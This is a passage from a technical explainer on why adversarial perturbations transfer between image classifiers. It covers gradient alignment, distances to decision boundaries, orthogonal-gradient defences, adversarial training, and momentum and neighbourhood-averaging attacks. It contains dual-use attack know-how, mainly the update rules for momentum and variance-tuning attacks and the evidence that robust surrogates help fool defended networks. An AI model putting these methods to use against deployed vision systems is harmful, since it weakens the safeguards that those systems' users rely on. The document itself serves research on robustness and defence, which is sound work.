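The formula may also explain why transfer can be stronger in one direction. In Liu and colleagues' tests, GoogLeNet misclassified 88% of the pictures perturbed with ResNet-152's gradient, while ResNet-152 misclassified 75% of those perturbed with GoogLeNet's. The alignment is the same whichever network is the surrogate, so in the linear account the difference must come from the victim's margin and gradient size. Adam, Smirnov and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization*, likewise attribute such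 asymmetries between two networks of the same design to differences in gradient size.

### How far away is the victim's boundary?

The same reasoning gives the distance at which the victim should err. Each unit of length along the surrogate's gradient lowers the victim's margin by $\|\nabla m_v\|_2\cos\theta$, so the margin reaches zero after

$$r = \frac{m_v}{\|\nabla m_v\|_2\,\cos\theta} = \frac{r_v^*}{\cos\theta}$$

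where $r_v^*$ is the victim's own shortest distance to the boundary. Here $\theta$ is strictly the angle between the surrogate's loss gradient and the victim's margin gradient. The published alignments compare two loss gradients, but this makes little difference when a single rival holds most of the remaining probability.

At an alignment of 0.02, the boundary should be 50 times as far away as along the victim's own gradient. The photograph in the earlier example, with a margin of 8 and a margin gradient of length 0.08, gives these distances:

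| Direction of the step | Cosine | Distance to the boundary | RMSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the victim's own gradient | 1 | 100 | 0.26 |
| Along the surrogate's gradient | 0.02 | 5,000 | 12.9 |
| Typical random direction that lowers the margin | 0.0026 | 38,800 | 100 |

A change with an RMSD of 12.9 is visible but leaves the photograph easy to recognise. A gradient almost perpendicular to the victim's can therefore still be very useful to an attacker willing to take a long step.

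Measured distances give similar results. The average shortest distances for CaffeNet and GoogLeNet are RMSDs of about 0.35 and 0.25, which give 17 and 12 when multiplied by 50. The estimates of 0.85 to 1 for EfficientNet give 43 to 50, though they probably overstate the shortest distance. Most of Liu and colleagues' pictures transferred at an RMSD of about 23.5, which is within the overall range of 12 to 50.

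GoogLeNet allows a closer comparison because its distance was measured and it was also one of the victims. Its alignment was 0.02 with VGG-16 and 0.01 with each ResNet, so its boundary should be at an RMSD of about 12 along VGG-16's gradient and 25 along a ResNet's. At an RMSD of about 23.5, GoogLeNet misclassified 93% of the pictures perturbed with VGG-16 and 86% to 88% of those perturbed with the ResNets. VGG-16's steps worked better, as predicted, but the ResNets' steps worked more often than they should have if the average picture needed an RMSD of 25.

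This is only an order-of-magnitude check. The shortest distances come from different pictures, and Liu and colleagues' photographs probably have larger margins than average. The alignments are also rounded to two decimal places, so a value of 0.01 could be from 0.005 to 0.015, and the predicted distance could be from 17 to 50.

An average cosine over many pictures also leaves the distance to the boundary uncertain, because the distance for each picture depends on one divided by its own cosine. Suppose the cosine is 0.035 for half the pictures and 0.005 for the other half. The average is 0.02, but reaching the boundary along the surrogate's gradient takes a step 29 times the shortest distance for the first half and 200 times for the second. If the cosine is negative for some pictures, the linear account predicts that no step along the surrogate's gradient will fool the victim on them.

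The part that two gradients share can also be larger than their alignment. Suppose each gradient is the sum of a part that both networks share and a part unrelated to anything in the other network. The alignment is then the square of the shared part's fraction of the gradient's length, so an alignment of 0.02 means the shared part is 14% as long as the whole gradient. If an attacker could isolate the shared part and step along it, the step would have an alignment of 0.14 with the victim's gradient and would reach the victim's boundary at 7 times the shortest distance instead of 50.

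### Where the linear account fails

If alignment controlled the distance as strictly as the formula says, a surrogate with four times the alignment should be much more effective. The results for ResNet-101 as the victim show a much smaller effect:

| Surrogate | Alignment with ResNet-101 | Predicted distance, as a multiple of the shortest | ResNet-101's error rate after one FG step |
|---|---|---|---|
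| ResNet-152 | 0.04 | 25 | 87% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.03 | 33 | 81% |
| VGG-16 | 0.02 | 50 | 84% |
| GoogLeNet | 0.01 | 100 | 75% |

The best-aligned surrogate caused the most errors and the worst-aligned caused the fewest, but the two error rates differ by only 12 percentage points. Perhaps ResNet-101's decision boundary is so close to most pictures that a step of this size crosses it whichever surrogate the attacker uses.

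Distances measured directly don't have this problem. Zeng and colleagues followed the sign of Inception-v3's gradient until each victim's prediction changed. The average distance was 39.6 brightness levels per pixel value for Inception-v4 and 54.7 for the adversarially trained network. The first figure fits the linear account well, since multiplying it by the alignment of 0.016 gives a shortest distance of about 0.6, which is plausible for an ImageNet network. The second figure doesn't fit, because the adversarially trained network's boundary was only 1.4 times as far away. That network's alignment was nearly eight times lower, so its boundary should have been nearly eight times as far, and farther still if adversarial training moved the boundary outwards, as it usually does.

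The linear account also underestimates the effect of random noise. If a network's boundary is at an RMSD of 0.35, the average for CaffeNet, noise with an RMSD of 23.6 would cross it only if the noise's cosine with the downhill direction were at least 0.015. That is nearly six times the typical size and should almost never happen. But noise of that size made Liu and colleagues' networks misclassify between 14% and 33% of the pictures. Some pictures are much closer to the boundary than average, but probably too few to explain these error rates. At an RMSD of about 23, these networks are no longer close to linear.

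Curvature can explain why the formula does worse for transferred steps than for direct ones. Like random steps, transferred steps have to be long, so even slight curvature can have a large effect. Over a step of length $r$, the victim's margin changes by approximately

$$\Delta m_v \approx -r\,\|\nabla m_v\|_2\cos\theta + \tfrac{1}{2}h r^2$$

where $h$ is the curvature of the margin along the step.

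If the margin tends to curve downwards along most directions, curvature shortens the distance to the boundary for every long step, and most of all for the worst-aligned ones. Suppose curvature alone would carry the photograph above over the boundary at an RMSD of 42. The distance at an alignment of 0.01 then drops from 25.8 to 20.0, while the distance at 0.04 barely changes, from 6.4 to 6.3. This would narrow the differences between surrogates and make noise more harmful, as in the measurements. The numbers are invented, though, and the published alignments don't show how much curvature the victims have along these steps.

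### Does alignment improve further along the step?

Because of curvature, the victim's gradient changes as the picture moves, and its alignment with the step can change too. Zeng and colleagues suspected that networks' gradients align more closely at their decision boundaries than at the original picture. To test this, they moved each picture in a random direction until it reached Inception-v3's boundary, and computed that network's gradient there. They followed this gradient to the victim's boundary and compared it with the victim's gradient there.

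With Inception-v4 as the victim, the alignment rose from 0.016 at the original picture to 0.018 at a single boundary point, and to 0.023 when Inception-v3's gradients were averaged over 20 boundary points. The corresponding figures for the adversarially trained network were 0.0021, 0.0026 and 0.0030. Averaging cancels whatever is peculiar to each point, which may explain part of the rise with 20 points. The single-point values are therefore better evidence about the boundary, and they show only a small improvement.

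The averaged gradient was still a much better attack direction. A sign step along it reached the victims' boundaries at a distance 24% to 52% shorter than a sign step along the ordinary gradient. For Inception-v4, the average distance fell from 39.6 to 21.2, a larger drop than a 44% rise in alignment would produce in a linear network.

In attacks that take many steps, alignment seems to get worse instead. Cheng and colleagues found that ResNet-152's gradient became less useful as an attack on Inception-v3 went on. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023) reports that the surrogate's and the victim's gradients may drift further apart after the first few steps. These results don't necessarily contradict Zeng and colleagues', because a random direction leads to an ordinary part of the boundary, whereas a long series of steps chosen for the surrogate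 may lead to a place where its gradient is unusual.

A step along the surrogate's gradient sometimes lowers the victim's loss instead of raising it. In *Switching Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Ma, Cheng and colleagues (2020) built an attack that tries such a step and queries the victim to check whether its loss has risen. They tested it on 1,000 images from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, with ResNet-101 as the surrogate and three other networks as victims. Between 37% and 46% of the steps lowered the victim's loss, depending on the victim and the version of the attack. If the surrogate's gradient were useless and the victim linear, the figure would be 50%.

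Ma and colleagues counted every step of every attack, which makes the surrogate look worse than it would for a single step from the original picture. Most pictures needed only a few steps. In the version that had a limit on Euclidean length and reversed failed steps, the typical picture took three or four queries, but the average was between 19 and 30, so a few difficult pictures supplied most of the steps.

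In a linear network, if a step in one direction lowers the loss, the opposite step must raise it. But when Ma and colleagues reversed the steps that had failed to raise the loss, it rose above its previous value only 44% to 53% of the time. In the remaining cases neither direction raised the loss, which can happen only if the loss curves. Switching to another randomly chosen surrogate's gradient for the same picture worked better, raising the loss in 68% to 87% of the failed cases.

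*FlyHack* (2026) suggests that transfer may not need a positive average alignment between gradients. It compared 50 computer models of a fly's visual system with six small convolutional networks, two at each of three sizes, trained from different random starting points. The average alignment between convolutional networks of the same size was −0.08, yet perturbations of a fixed size transferred between them half the time. The fly models had an average alignment of 0.14 and a transfer rate of 61%. But when each perturbation was scaled to how easily its surrogate was fooled, transfer was more common between the convolutional networks (29%) than between the fly models (15%). This is weak evidence against the linear account, because the figures for the convolutional networks rest on only 24 yes-or-no outcomes and none of the models is an ImageNet classifier.

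### Why perpendicular gradients don't rule out transfer

Two networks can have perpendicular gradients almost everywhere and still make nearly the same decisions. For example, their boundaries could be two zigzag lines around the same horizontal line, with every segment at 45 degrees and one line rising wherever the other falls. The gradients point straight across these boundaries, so they are perpendicular except at the corners. A short step can take a picture from just below both lines across only one of them. But a step much longer than the zigzags' teeth crosses both, even if it follows only one network's gradient.

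*TRS* (2021) makes this point mathematically. Its authors call a network $\beta$-smooth if its gradient changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance. For such a victim, a step of length $r$ raises the loss by at most

$$r\,\|g_v\|_2\cos\theta + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta r^2$$

When the gradients are perpendicular, the first term vanishes but the second remains. Transfer is certain to be weak only if $\beta$ is also small, meaning that the gradient stays nearly perpendicular along the whole step. For the zigzag boundaries, $\beta$ is large because the gradient turns sharply at every corner. Finding out whether real networks' boundaries run close together in this way requires measurement.

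### Training networks to have perpendicular gradients

Comparing existing networks can't show that alignment causes transfer, since well-aligned networks may also be alike in many other ways. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) reports that adversarial training made the gradients of two architectures much less correlated and that transferred perturbations then fooled the networks less often. But adversarial training also makes networks harder to fool directly, which could itself explain the drop in transfer. Wang, Zheng and colleagues report almost the reverse for newer defences, which share weak directions with others of the same family and are vulnerable to attacks computed on those others. The two papers disagree about what robust training does to alignment, but in both, more alignment goes with more transfer.

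A better test is to change the alignment deliberately, as Jalwana and colleagues did in *Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks*. They trained a reference network and fixed its parameters, then trained a second network of the same design on the usual loss plus a penalty proportional to its gradient alignment with the reference network. They attacked the reference network and tested the perturbations on the second network, using 1,000 pictures that both classified correctly.

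| Design and data | Alignment without penalty | Alignment with penalty | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 0.38 | 0.007 | 90.5% | 86.2% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.13 | 0.002 | 91.4% | 88.0% |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | 0.15 | 0.003 | 92.5% | 87.0% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 0.52 | 0.002 | 58.1% | 53.2% |

The penalty almost eliminated the alignment and reduced transfer, but it also lowered accuracy by three to six percentage points. When pixel values could change by up to 5% of their range, or about 13 brightness levels, VGG-11's robustness to transferred attacks improved by 56% to 68% for three multi-step attacks, but by only 37% for a single sign step. The ResNets gained less, improving by 22% and 17% against one of the multi-step attacks, compared with 56% for VGG-11.

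On ImageNet, the researchers also tried penalties of different strengths, which reduced the alignment to 0.35, 0.012 and 0.002, and the networks became harder to fool with each reduction. This graded response is stronger evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of two networks. But training ImageNet networks from scratch would have taken too much computation, so the researchers started all the ordinary VGG-16s from the same pretrained parameters and retrained only the last layers. Their alignment of 0.52 therefore shouldn't be compared with the 0.01 to 0.04 between independently trained networks.

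The penalty may also have changed more than the alignment. The researchers penalised the VGG-16 with perpendicular gradients only for its alignment with another VGG-16, but it was also harder than an ordinary VGG-16 to fool with perturbations computed on ResNet-34, DenseNet-161 and SqueezeNet. Perhaps all these networks share some weak directions, and the penalty removed them from the new network. But it could equally have moved the boundary further away or made the gradient less informative, which would weaken attacks from any surrogate.

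*Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes an earlier experiment with a better control. The researchers trained 16 pairs of small networks on MNIST digits, eight pairs to have parallel gradients and eight to have perpendicular ones, so both groups had an extra training goal. The median transfer rate was about 92% for the parallel pairs and 17% for the perpendicular ones. It's hard to attribute a gap this large to anything but the direction of the gradients, at least for small networks and digits.

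The remaining 17% is consistent with alignment at the original picture mattering a great deal but not being the only factor. *TRS* supports this with an experiment that added a second penalty, which makes networks smoother, when training groups of networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Each penalty contributed to the group's resistance to attack. Making the gradients perpendicular at the training pictures helped more when the networks were also smooth enough for the gradients to stay that way nearby.

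## How close together do different networks place their boundaries?

Two networks' boundaries can run close together even where their gradients are nearly perpendicular, like the two zigzag lines above. Liu and colleagues' maps suggest that this happens in real networks, since the outlines around the anemone fish were similar for all five, but the maps show only one plane through one photograph. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues measured the distance between boundaries over whole test sets.

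### Measuring the gap

For each test input $x$, Tramèr and colleagues moved in a straight line towards a second point $x'$, which they chose in three ways:

- **Adversarial direction:** $x'$ is a perturbed version of $x$ that fools the surrogate, usually the result of an FG step.
- **Legitimate direction:** $x'$ is the nearest test input with a different label.
- **Random direction:** $x'$ is a randomly generated input that the surrogate puts in a different class from $x$.

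If $d$ is the unit vector from $x$ towards $x'$, the minimum distance for a classifier $f$ is the length at which its prediction first changes:

$$D_f(x) = \min\{t > 0 : f(x + t\,d) \neq f(x)\}$$

The inter-boundary distance, $|D_s(x) - D_v(x)|$, is the difference between the surrogate's minimum distance and the victim's along the same line. If the surrogate's boundary is 1.6 away and the victim's is 1.9 away, the inter-boundary distance is 0.3. A step of 1.7 fools only the surrogate, and a step of 2 fools both. If the victim's boundary were 1.3 away, the inter-boundary distance would still be 0.3, but a step just long enough to fool the surrogate would also fool the victim.

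The researchers compared three kinds of classifier: logistic regression, a fully connected neural network, and a support vector machine, which separates classes by the widest possible margin. They trained the classifiers on MNIST digits and on DREBIN, a collection of Android apps labelled as malware or harmless. They then searched along each line in steps of 0.05.

For most pairs of classifiers and most directions, the average gap between the two boundaries was smaller than the average distance from the input to the surrogate's boundary. In the legitimate direction on MNIST, for example, the logistic regression's boundary was about 4 away, and the other classifiers' boundaries were less than 1 from it. The boundaries were nearest in adversarial directions and farthest in random ones. The main exception was the support vector machine, which had much larger gaps in the adversarial direction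 when used as the surrogate. Tramèr and colleagues suspect this is because their version trains a separate classifier for each class, which changes how the attack has to compute its perturbations.

### How far does the step have to overshoot?

For a pair of fully connected networks on MNIST, the surrogate's boundary was on average 1.64 away in the adversarial direction, and the average gap between the surrogate's and victim's boundaries was 0.32. With pixel values from 0 to 1, these distances correspond to RMSDs of about 15 and 3 on the 0 to 255 scale. A step about a fifth longer than the distance to the surrogate's boundary should therefore often cross the victim's boundary too. The FG steps in these experiments had a length of 5, about three times the average distance to the surrogate's boundary, and about 95% of those that fooled one fully connected network also fooled another.

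These averages don't show how many digits have a gap much wider than 0.32. The DREBIN distances are harder to interpret because many of the points the researchers tested correspond to no possible app. An app either has a feature or lacks it, but the researchers let features take fractional values when measuring distances.

Lengthening the step by a fifth is also far too little for photographs. In Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' tests, a single sign step computed from GoogLeNet's own gradient fooled it on 90% of ImageNet pictures at an RMSD of about 6. Liu and colleagues' sign steps were nearly four times as large, and networks other than the surrogate still classified about a quarter of the pictures correctly. The two studies used different networks and pictures, but a step on ImageNet probably has to be several times as long to fool other networks as to fool the surrogate alone.

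The linear account of transfer predicts a difference like this. If two flat boundaries are equally close to a picture, the gradients need a cosine of about 0.84 for the victim's boundary to be only a fifth farther away along the surrogate's gradient. Tramèr and colleagues don't report how closely their networks' gradients align, but the ImageNet networks had cosines of 0.01 to 0.04. The small gaps on MNIST therefore can't explain how perturbations transfer between networks whose gradients are almost perpendicular. The same paper's other main experiment, which counts the directions that lead to an error, is more helpful here.

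### Counting the directions that work

In the linear account, the boundary is flat and lies at a distance $r^*$. A step of length $\epsilon$ crosses it if $\epsilon\alpha > r^*$, where $\alpha$ is the cosine of the angle between the step and the shortest route to the boundary.

Tramèr and colleagues asked how many such steps can all be perpendicular to one another. They proved that at most $1/\alpha^2$ orthogonal unit vectors can each have a cosine of at least $\alpha$ with the gradient. The proof uses Pythagoras' theorem. The squared cosines between the gradient and any set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so $k$ directions with cosines of at least $\alpha$ must satisfy

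$$k\,\alpha^2 \leq 1$$

This limit is attainable. The diagonal of a cube makes the same angle with all three edges that meet at its corner, and each cosine is $1/\sqrt{3}$. Similarly, the diagonal of a $k$-dimensional cube has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{k}$ with each of the $k$ edges that meet at its corner. If the gradient lies along the diagonal, these edges are the directions the attacker wants.

Setting $\alpha = r^*/\epsilon$ gives about $(\epsilon/r^*)^2$ perpendicular directions that all reach the boundary, so doubling the step size $\epsilon$ allows four times as many. The researchers don't know $r^*$, so they guess the rise in loss $\gamma$ that would cause an error and set $\alpha = \gamma/(\epsilon\|g\|_2)$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss. (The paper prints this fraction upside down.) They try several values of $\gamma$, test every direction on the network, and keep the set that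 causes the most errors.

The experiments used two pairs of MNIST networks, with steps of length 5 for the fully connected pair. They also included tests of random mixtures of the directions found.

| Pair of networks | Directions that fool the surrogate | Directions that also fool the victim | Mixtures that fool the surrogate | Mixtures that fool the victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 | 99% | 89% |
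| Convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 | 80% | 63% |

By the lemma, 44 perpendicular directions can't all be within 81 degrees of the gradient. Many steps mostly perpendicular to the gradient must therefore have fooled the surrogate, and more than half of the directions also fooled the victim.

The average of 44 is higher than the formula predicts for a typical digit, which at a distance of 1.64 and a step of 5 should have only about nine directions. The surrogate in this experiment was shallower than the network used for the distance measurements, and the most vulnerable digits, with over 200 directions each, raise the average. Clipping also complicates the comparison because, as Paiton and colleagues found, it leaves such directions no longer exactly perpendicular.

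The convolutional networks are closer in design to the networks that classify photographs, but only 15% of their adversarial directions transferred, compared with 56% for the fully connected pair. The paper's abstract reports an adversarial space of about 25 dimensions, which is the figure for the fully connected networks; the convolutional pair shared about two.

Mixtures fooled the convolutional victim 63% of the time, although few of the individual directions did. If the mixtures contain only positive amounts of each direction, that would help explain the difference. Equal parts of all the directions add up to the gradient, so a positive mixture is usually much closer to the gradient than any single direction is.

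For malware, the researchers used a different method, changing up to ten yes-or-no features at a time. They found an average of 42 separate sets of changes per app, 22 of which also fooled the victim. Changing ten random features caused no more errors than changing none.

### How perpendicular steps can both succeed

In the earlier photograph example, a step of 5,000 reached the victim's boundary at a cosine of 0.02. By the lemma, up to 2,500 mutually perpendicular directions can each have that cosine. The gradients of two surrogates could be two of these directions, and steps along both would then reach the boundary of a linear victim even though the steps are perpendicular to each other.

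But 2,500 directions are less than 2% of the 150,528 dimensions, and a random direction typically has a cosine of only 0.0026 with the target's gradient. Something must make the surrogate's gradient align with the target's more closely than chance would. Tramèr and colleagues argue that the adversarial regions of two networks are more likely to overlap when those regions have more dimensions, but this can't fully explain the overlap they found. Two randomly placed 44-dimensional subspaces of a 784-dimensional space almost never share a single direction, just as two random lines through the same point in a room almost never coincide. The 25 shared directions must come from something that both networks learned.

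A follow-up, *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), counted adversarial directions for 500 ImageNet pictures, up to a maximum of 100 per picture. It extended the method to steps that change every pixel value by the same amount, for which the same limit of $1/\alpha^2$ holds. An ordinary Inception-v3 had more than 50 adversarial directions for 30% of the pictures. The paper calls such a region a cone rather than a subspace, because a subspace contains the point of zero perturbation, where the network is still correct. A network for photographs can therefore have many adversarial directions, but the experiment didn't measure how many of them a second network shares.

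*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (2019) describes an attempt to shrink the shared region by training the networks in an ensemble to have misaligned gradients. This made the ensemble harder to fool with transferred perturbations. The result supports the idea of a shared region, but because the training changed the alignment directly, it can't show whether the number of shared directions matters separately from alignment.

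### Does adversarial training move the boundary?

Tramèr and colleagues repeated their distance measurements with an adversarially trained MNIST network as the victim. The average gap in the adversarial direction rose from 0.32 to 0.63. Adding the surrogate's minimum distance of 1.64 gives 2.27, which is less than half the step of 5, so the step could still easily cross the wider gap.

They concluded that the defence had left the boundary roughly where it was and had mainly damaged the gradient, an effect called gradient masking. An attacker who follows the network's own gradient then misses the nearby boundary, while an attacker with another network's gradient may not. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* found the same on ImageNet with two versions of Inception-v3, whose pixel values could change by up to 16 levels:

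| Single-step attack | Error rate of ordinary network | Error rate of adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| Step along the network's own gradient | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Step along Inception-v4's gradient | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Small random step, then along its own gradient | 80.0% | 64.8% |

The defended network made more errors after a step along Inception-v4's gradient than after one along its own. Taking a small random step before computing the gradient more than doubled the defended network's error rate, although the total change to the image stayed within the same limit.

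Both of these defended networks come from 2017 or earlier, and their developers trained them on single-step perturbations. But Paiton and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 that stronger adversarial training does move the boundary, and that it leaves far fewer directions in which a short step crosses it. For every picture, an ordinary network's boundary lay within a length of 0.5 along each of the ten nearest perpendicular directions. In the adversarially trained network, this was true of the nearest direction for only 28% of pictures and of the tenth for about 4%.

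Transfer attacks on recent robust ImageNet networks also suggest a much wider gap. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested such attacks on nine robust networks at a limit of 4/255, using ordinary networks as surrogates. Against a ResNet-50 with standard adversarial training, the transfer attacks succeeded on 1% to 3% of pictures, while AutoAttack, a standard set of direct attacks, succeeded on 44%. Against four of the strongest defended networks, the transfer attacks succeeded on about 1% or less, and AutoAttack on 26% to 28%. These networks therefore still have a boundary within 4/255 for at least a quarter of the pictures, but the ordinary surrogates' perturbations almost never reach it. Larger limits helped surprisingly little against the defended ResNet-50, and the only attack in that comparison to succeed on more than 30% of pictures also queried the victim.

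When the surrogate was also robust, the success rate of one of the attacks against a strongly defended Swin network rose from 0.5% to 8.2%. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, found a similar pattern at a limit of 16/255. Their robust networks classified roughly 65% of unaltered ImageNet pictures correctly. Average accuracy fell to 48% after attacks from ordinary surrogates and to 13% after attacks from other robust networks. This suggests that robust networks have boundaries close to one another in directions that ordinary networks' gradients don't reveal.

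None of these newer studies measured the gap itself, so the evidence is indirect. Awad and colleagues also trained their networks on changes of at most 2/255, an eighth of the limit in their attack, so their result is weak evidence about stronger defences. Adversarial training barely moved the boundary in the MNIST experiments, but those tested a weak defence against a very long step, so the finding does not hold in general. A small step computed on an ordinary surrogate usually falls well short of the boundary in today's stronger networks.

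### Is transfer only a matter of where the boundaries are?

Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, claim that transfer depends solely on the two networks' decision boundaries. Their proof uses one picture $x$ and one perturbed version $x'$. If $x'$ fools the surrogate, one of the surrogate's boundaries separates the two points. The perturbed picture also fools the victim if and only if one of the victim's boundaries separates them.

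This is true, but it restates transfer without explaining it. A decision boundary is by definition where the prediction changes, so saying $x'$ is across the victim's boundary is the same as saying the victim changed its prediction. The proof would hold even if perturbations never transferred. Tramèr and colleagues' measurements are more informative because the gaps could have been large. They also built an artificial task on which perturbations don't transfer, so accurate classifiers don't always have the same weaknesses.

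Some researchers had argued that similar boundaries can't explain transfer, because similarity is symmetrical but success rates often change when the surrogate and the victim switch roles. Katzir and Elovici reply that transfer has to be judged one perturbation at a time. A step computed on network A goes in a different direction from one computed on network B, so the two steps meet different parts of both boundaries. Their success rates can therefore differ even if the boundaries are alike overall.

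Boundaries alone don't determine how often an attack works. They determine whether a given $x'$ transfers, but the attacker first has to find $x'$, and a gradient attack does so using the surrogate's gradient at the original picture. Two networks can have identical boundaries but different gradients at that picture. This matters for the defended Inception-v3, where steps along its own gradient missed nearby errors.

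Boundary positions explain more when researchers measure them in one direction and use them to predict errors in another. Zeng and colleagues did something close to this on ImageNet and found that networks whose boundaries are farther away along natural directions tend to be harder to fool. They say this is why transformers are more robust than convolutional networks.

Katzir and Elovici conclude from their experiments that an attacker can't predict whether a particular perturbation will transfer. On MNIST, they made 100 perturbations for each of 1,000 digits and tested them on 100 networks that differed from the surrogate only in their random starting parameters. The average success rate was 8%. A similar test on CIFAR-10 gave 36%. Results also depended on which of two identically designed surrogates was used. Among the CIFAR-10 perturbations that fooled at least one victim network, the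 two surrogates' versions had the same outcome only 27% of the time.

These low rates are partly due to the attack, which moves along the surrogate's boundary and returns points that barely cross it. Such points fail to fool the victim whenever its boundary is even slightly farther away. FG steps of length 5 transferred between Tramèr and colleagues' convolutional MNIST networks 68% of the time. The two results come from different networks, but the gap between them is what one would expect if the boundaries are close together without coinciding.

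The results are also more predictable than the conclusion suggests. On MNIST, the success rates of different perturbations of the same digit had an average standard deviation of only 0.02, compared with 0.18 across all perturbations. An attacker could therefore test a digit on several networks of the same design and learn a good deal about how likely it is to fool another. This works less well if the victim's design is unknown. When Katzir and Elovici tried the same MNIST perturbations on random forests, the average success rate rose to 74%, and the success rates had a correlation of only 0.24 with those for neural networks. Their warning is reasonable for an attacker who has one picture, one attempt and no idea what kind of classifier the victim is, but it applies less well to an attacker who can choose among many pictures and take a longer step.

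## Why can one crude step transfer better than many precise ones, and which surrogates guide best?

In the 2026 benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, VGG-16 misclassified 54.6% of the pictures after a single sign step computed on ResNet-50. When the attack instead took ten steps, each a tenth as large, and recomputed the gradient before each one, ResNet-50's error rate rose from 49.2% to 99.6%, but VGG-16's fell to 36.5%. The other eleven victims also each made fewer errors after ten steps than after one. Both tests used the same pictures and victims, so the victims' ordinary mistakes can't explain the difference.

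### Fitting the surrogate too closely

Wang, Ge and colleagues say that the ten-step attack overfits the surrogate. In training, a network overfits when it learns accidental details of its training pictures and then does badly on new ones. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* (Ma, Farahmand and colleagues, 2023) describes how an earlier paper extended the idea to attacks, with the perturbation corresponding to the parameters that training adjusts, the surrogate to the training data, and the victim to the new pictures.

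This can happen because the gradient of the loss weights each wrong class by its current probability. Suppose that after a few steps on a photograph of a cat, the surrogate gives "dog" a probability of 98% and "fox" 1%, while the victim still gives "cat" 70%, "fox" 25% and "dog" 5%. The surrogate's gradient points almost entirely towards "dog", although "fox" is the victim's most probable wrong class. The next step raises the surrogate's probability for "dog" further, and the two gradients differ even more in direction.

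*Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* tested this explanation and a second one, that different hidden units are active in different networks. In a ReLU network, a hidden unit passes the gradient on if its input is positive and blocks it otherwise. The researchers ran an iterative attack on ten pairs of VGG-19 networks and replaced either the probabilities or the pattern of active units in the surrogate's gradient with the victim's. Each replacement made the perturbations transfer much better. The probabilities mattered more in the early steps, and the active units slightly more at the end.

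A real attacker can't get these ingredients from the victim, but can keep the surrogate from becoming so confident in the wrong class. The paper's attack mixes the surrogate's middle-layer values for the perturbed and clean pictures, then computes the gradient from the mixture. The gradients stayed better aligned, especially after the first 20 steps, and the success rate after 100 steps rose by four percentage points.

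A simpler handicap of the ten-step attack is that its perturbations are smaller. One sign step moves every pixel value by the full 16 levels. Ten steps of 1.6 add up to 16 only where the slope keeps the same sign throughout. If the sign were random at each step, a typical value would end up $1.6 \times \sqrt{10}$, or about 5 levels, from where it started. Real perturbations probably have a root-mean-square size between 5 and 16 levels.

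This could matter a great deal, since longer perturbations transferred better in tests by Liu and colleagues and by Mao and colleagues. The replacement experiment shows that overfitting is real, but part of the single step's advantage in the benchmark may come simply from using the full perturbation allowed.

### Momentum

Momentum is the simplest remedy. The attacker keeps a running total of the gradients and steps along the sign of the total:

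$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(x_t)}{\|\nabla_x L(x_t)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \text{clip}\left(x_t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(g_{t+1})\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, $\mu$ sets how much of the old total carries over at each step, and $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values. "Clip" now also keeps each pixel's total change from its original value within the attack's limit. With $\mu = 1$, a common choice, every gradient so far counts equally.

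Suppose one pixel's slopes over five steps, after the division, are in the proportions +5, −1, −1, −1 and −1. A plain iterative attack moves the pixel up once and down four times, a net change of −4.8 levels. With momentum, the running totals are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, so the pixel moves up every time and gains 8 levels, because the strong slope at the original picture outweighs the weak later ones. Momentum helps if the early gradients agree best with the victim's, as they did for the VGG-19 pairs. It also makes the perturbation longer, because fewer pixels reverse direction.

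The division matters too. Ma, Farahmand and colleagues found that ResNet-50's input gradient had an average length of 0.056 on clean pictures and 0.453 on pictures that a 20-step attack had perturbed. Without the division, the late gradients could therefore count about eight times as much as the first one.

In the benchmark, adding momentum raised VGG-16's error rate from 36.5% to 57.9%, slightly above the single step's 54.6%, and the attack still fooled the surrogate on 99.9% of the pictures. The single step worked better against DiffPure, the defence that cleans pictures with a diffusion model. DiffPure's error rate was 15.8% after one step and 13.3% after ten steps with momentum.

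### Averaging over nearby pictures

Momentum combines gradients from along the attack's path. The attacker can also combine gradients from pictures scattered around the current one. Variance tuning, one of the best-known methods of this kind, first computes how far the average gradient in the neighbourhood differs from the gradient at the picture itself:

$$V(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[\nabla_{x'} L(x')\right] - \nabla_x L(x)$$

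where $x'$ is a random picture near $x$ and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average. It then adds $V$ to the gradient before updating the momentum:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(x_t) + V(x_t)}{\|\nabla_x L(x_t) + V(x_t)\|_1}$$

In this form, used by Wang, Ge and colleagues, the picture's own gradient cancels out, so the attack follows the average gradient of the neighbourhood.

Averaging the surrogate's gradients at several points should help if the part shared with the victim's gradient varies less from point to point than the rest. In the earlier model, an alignment of 0.02 means that the shared part is 14% as long as each network's whole gradient. If the attacker averages gradients at 20 points and their unshared parts are unrelated, the shared part keeps its length while the unshared part shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{20}$. The shared part is then 54% as long as the average gradient,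 and alignment with the victim rises from 0.02 to about 0.076.

Real gains from averaging are smaller, because the parts of the gradient that the two networks don't share are also similar at neighbouring points. When Zeng and colleagues averaged gradients over 20 boundary points, the alignment with Inception-v4 rose by less than half.

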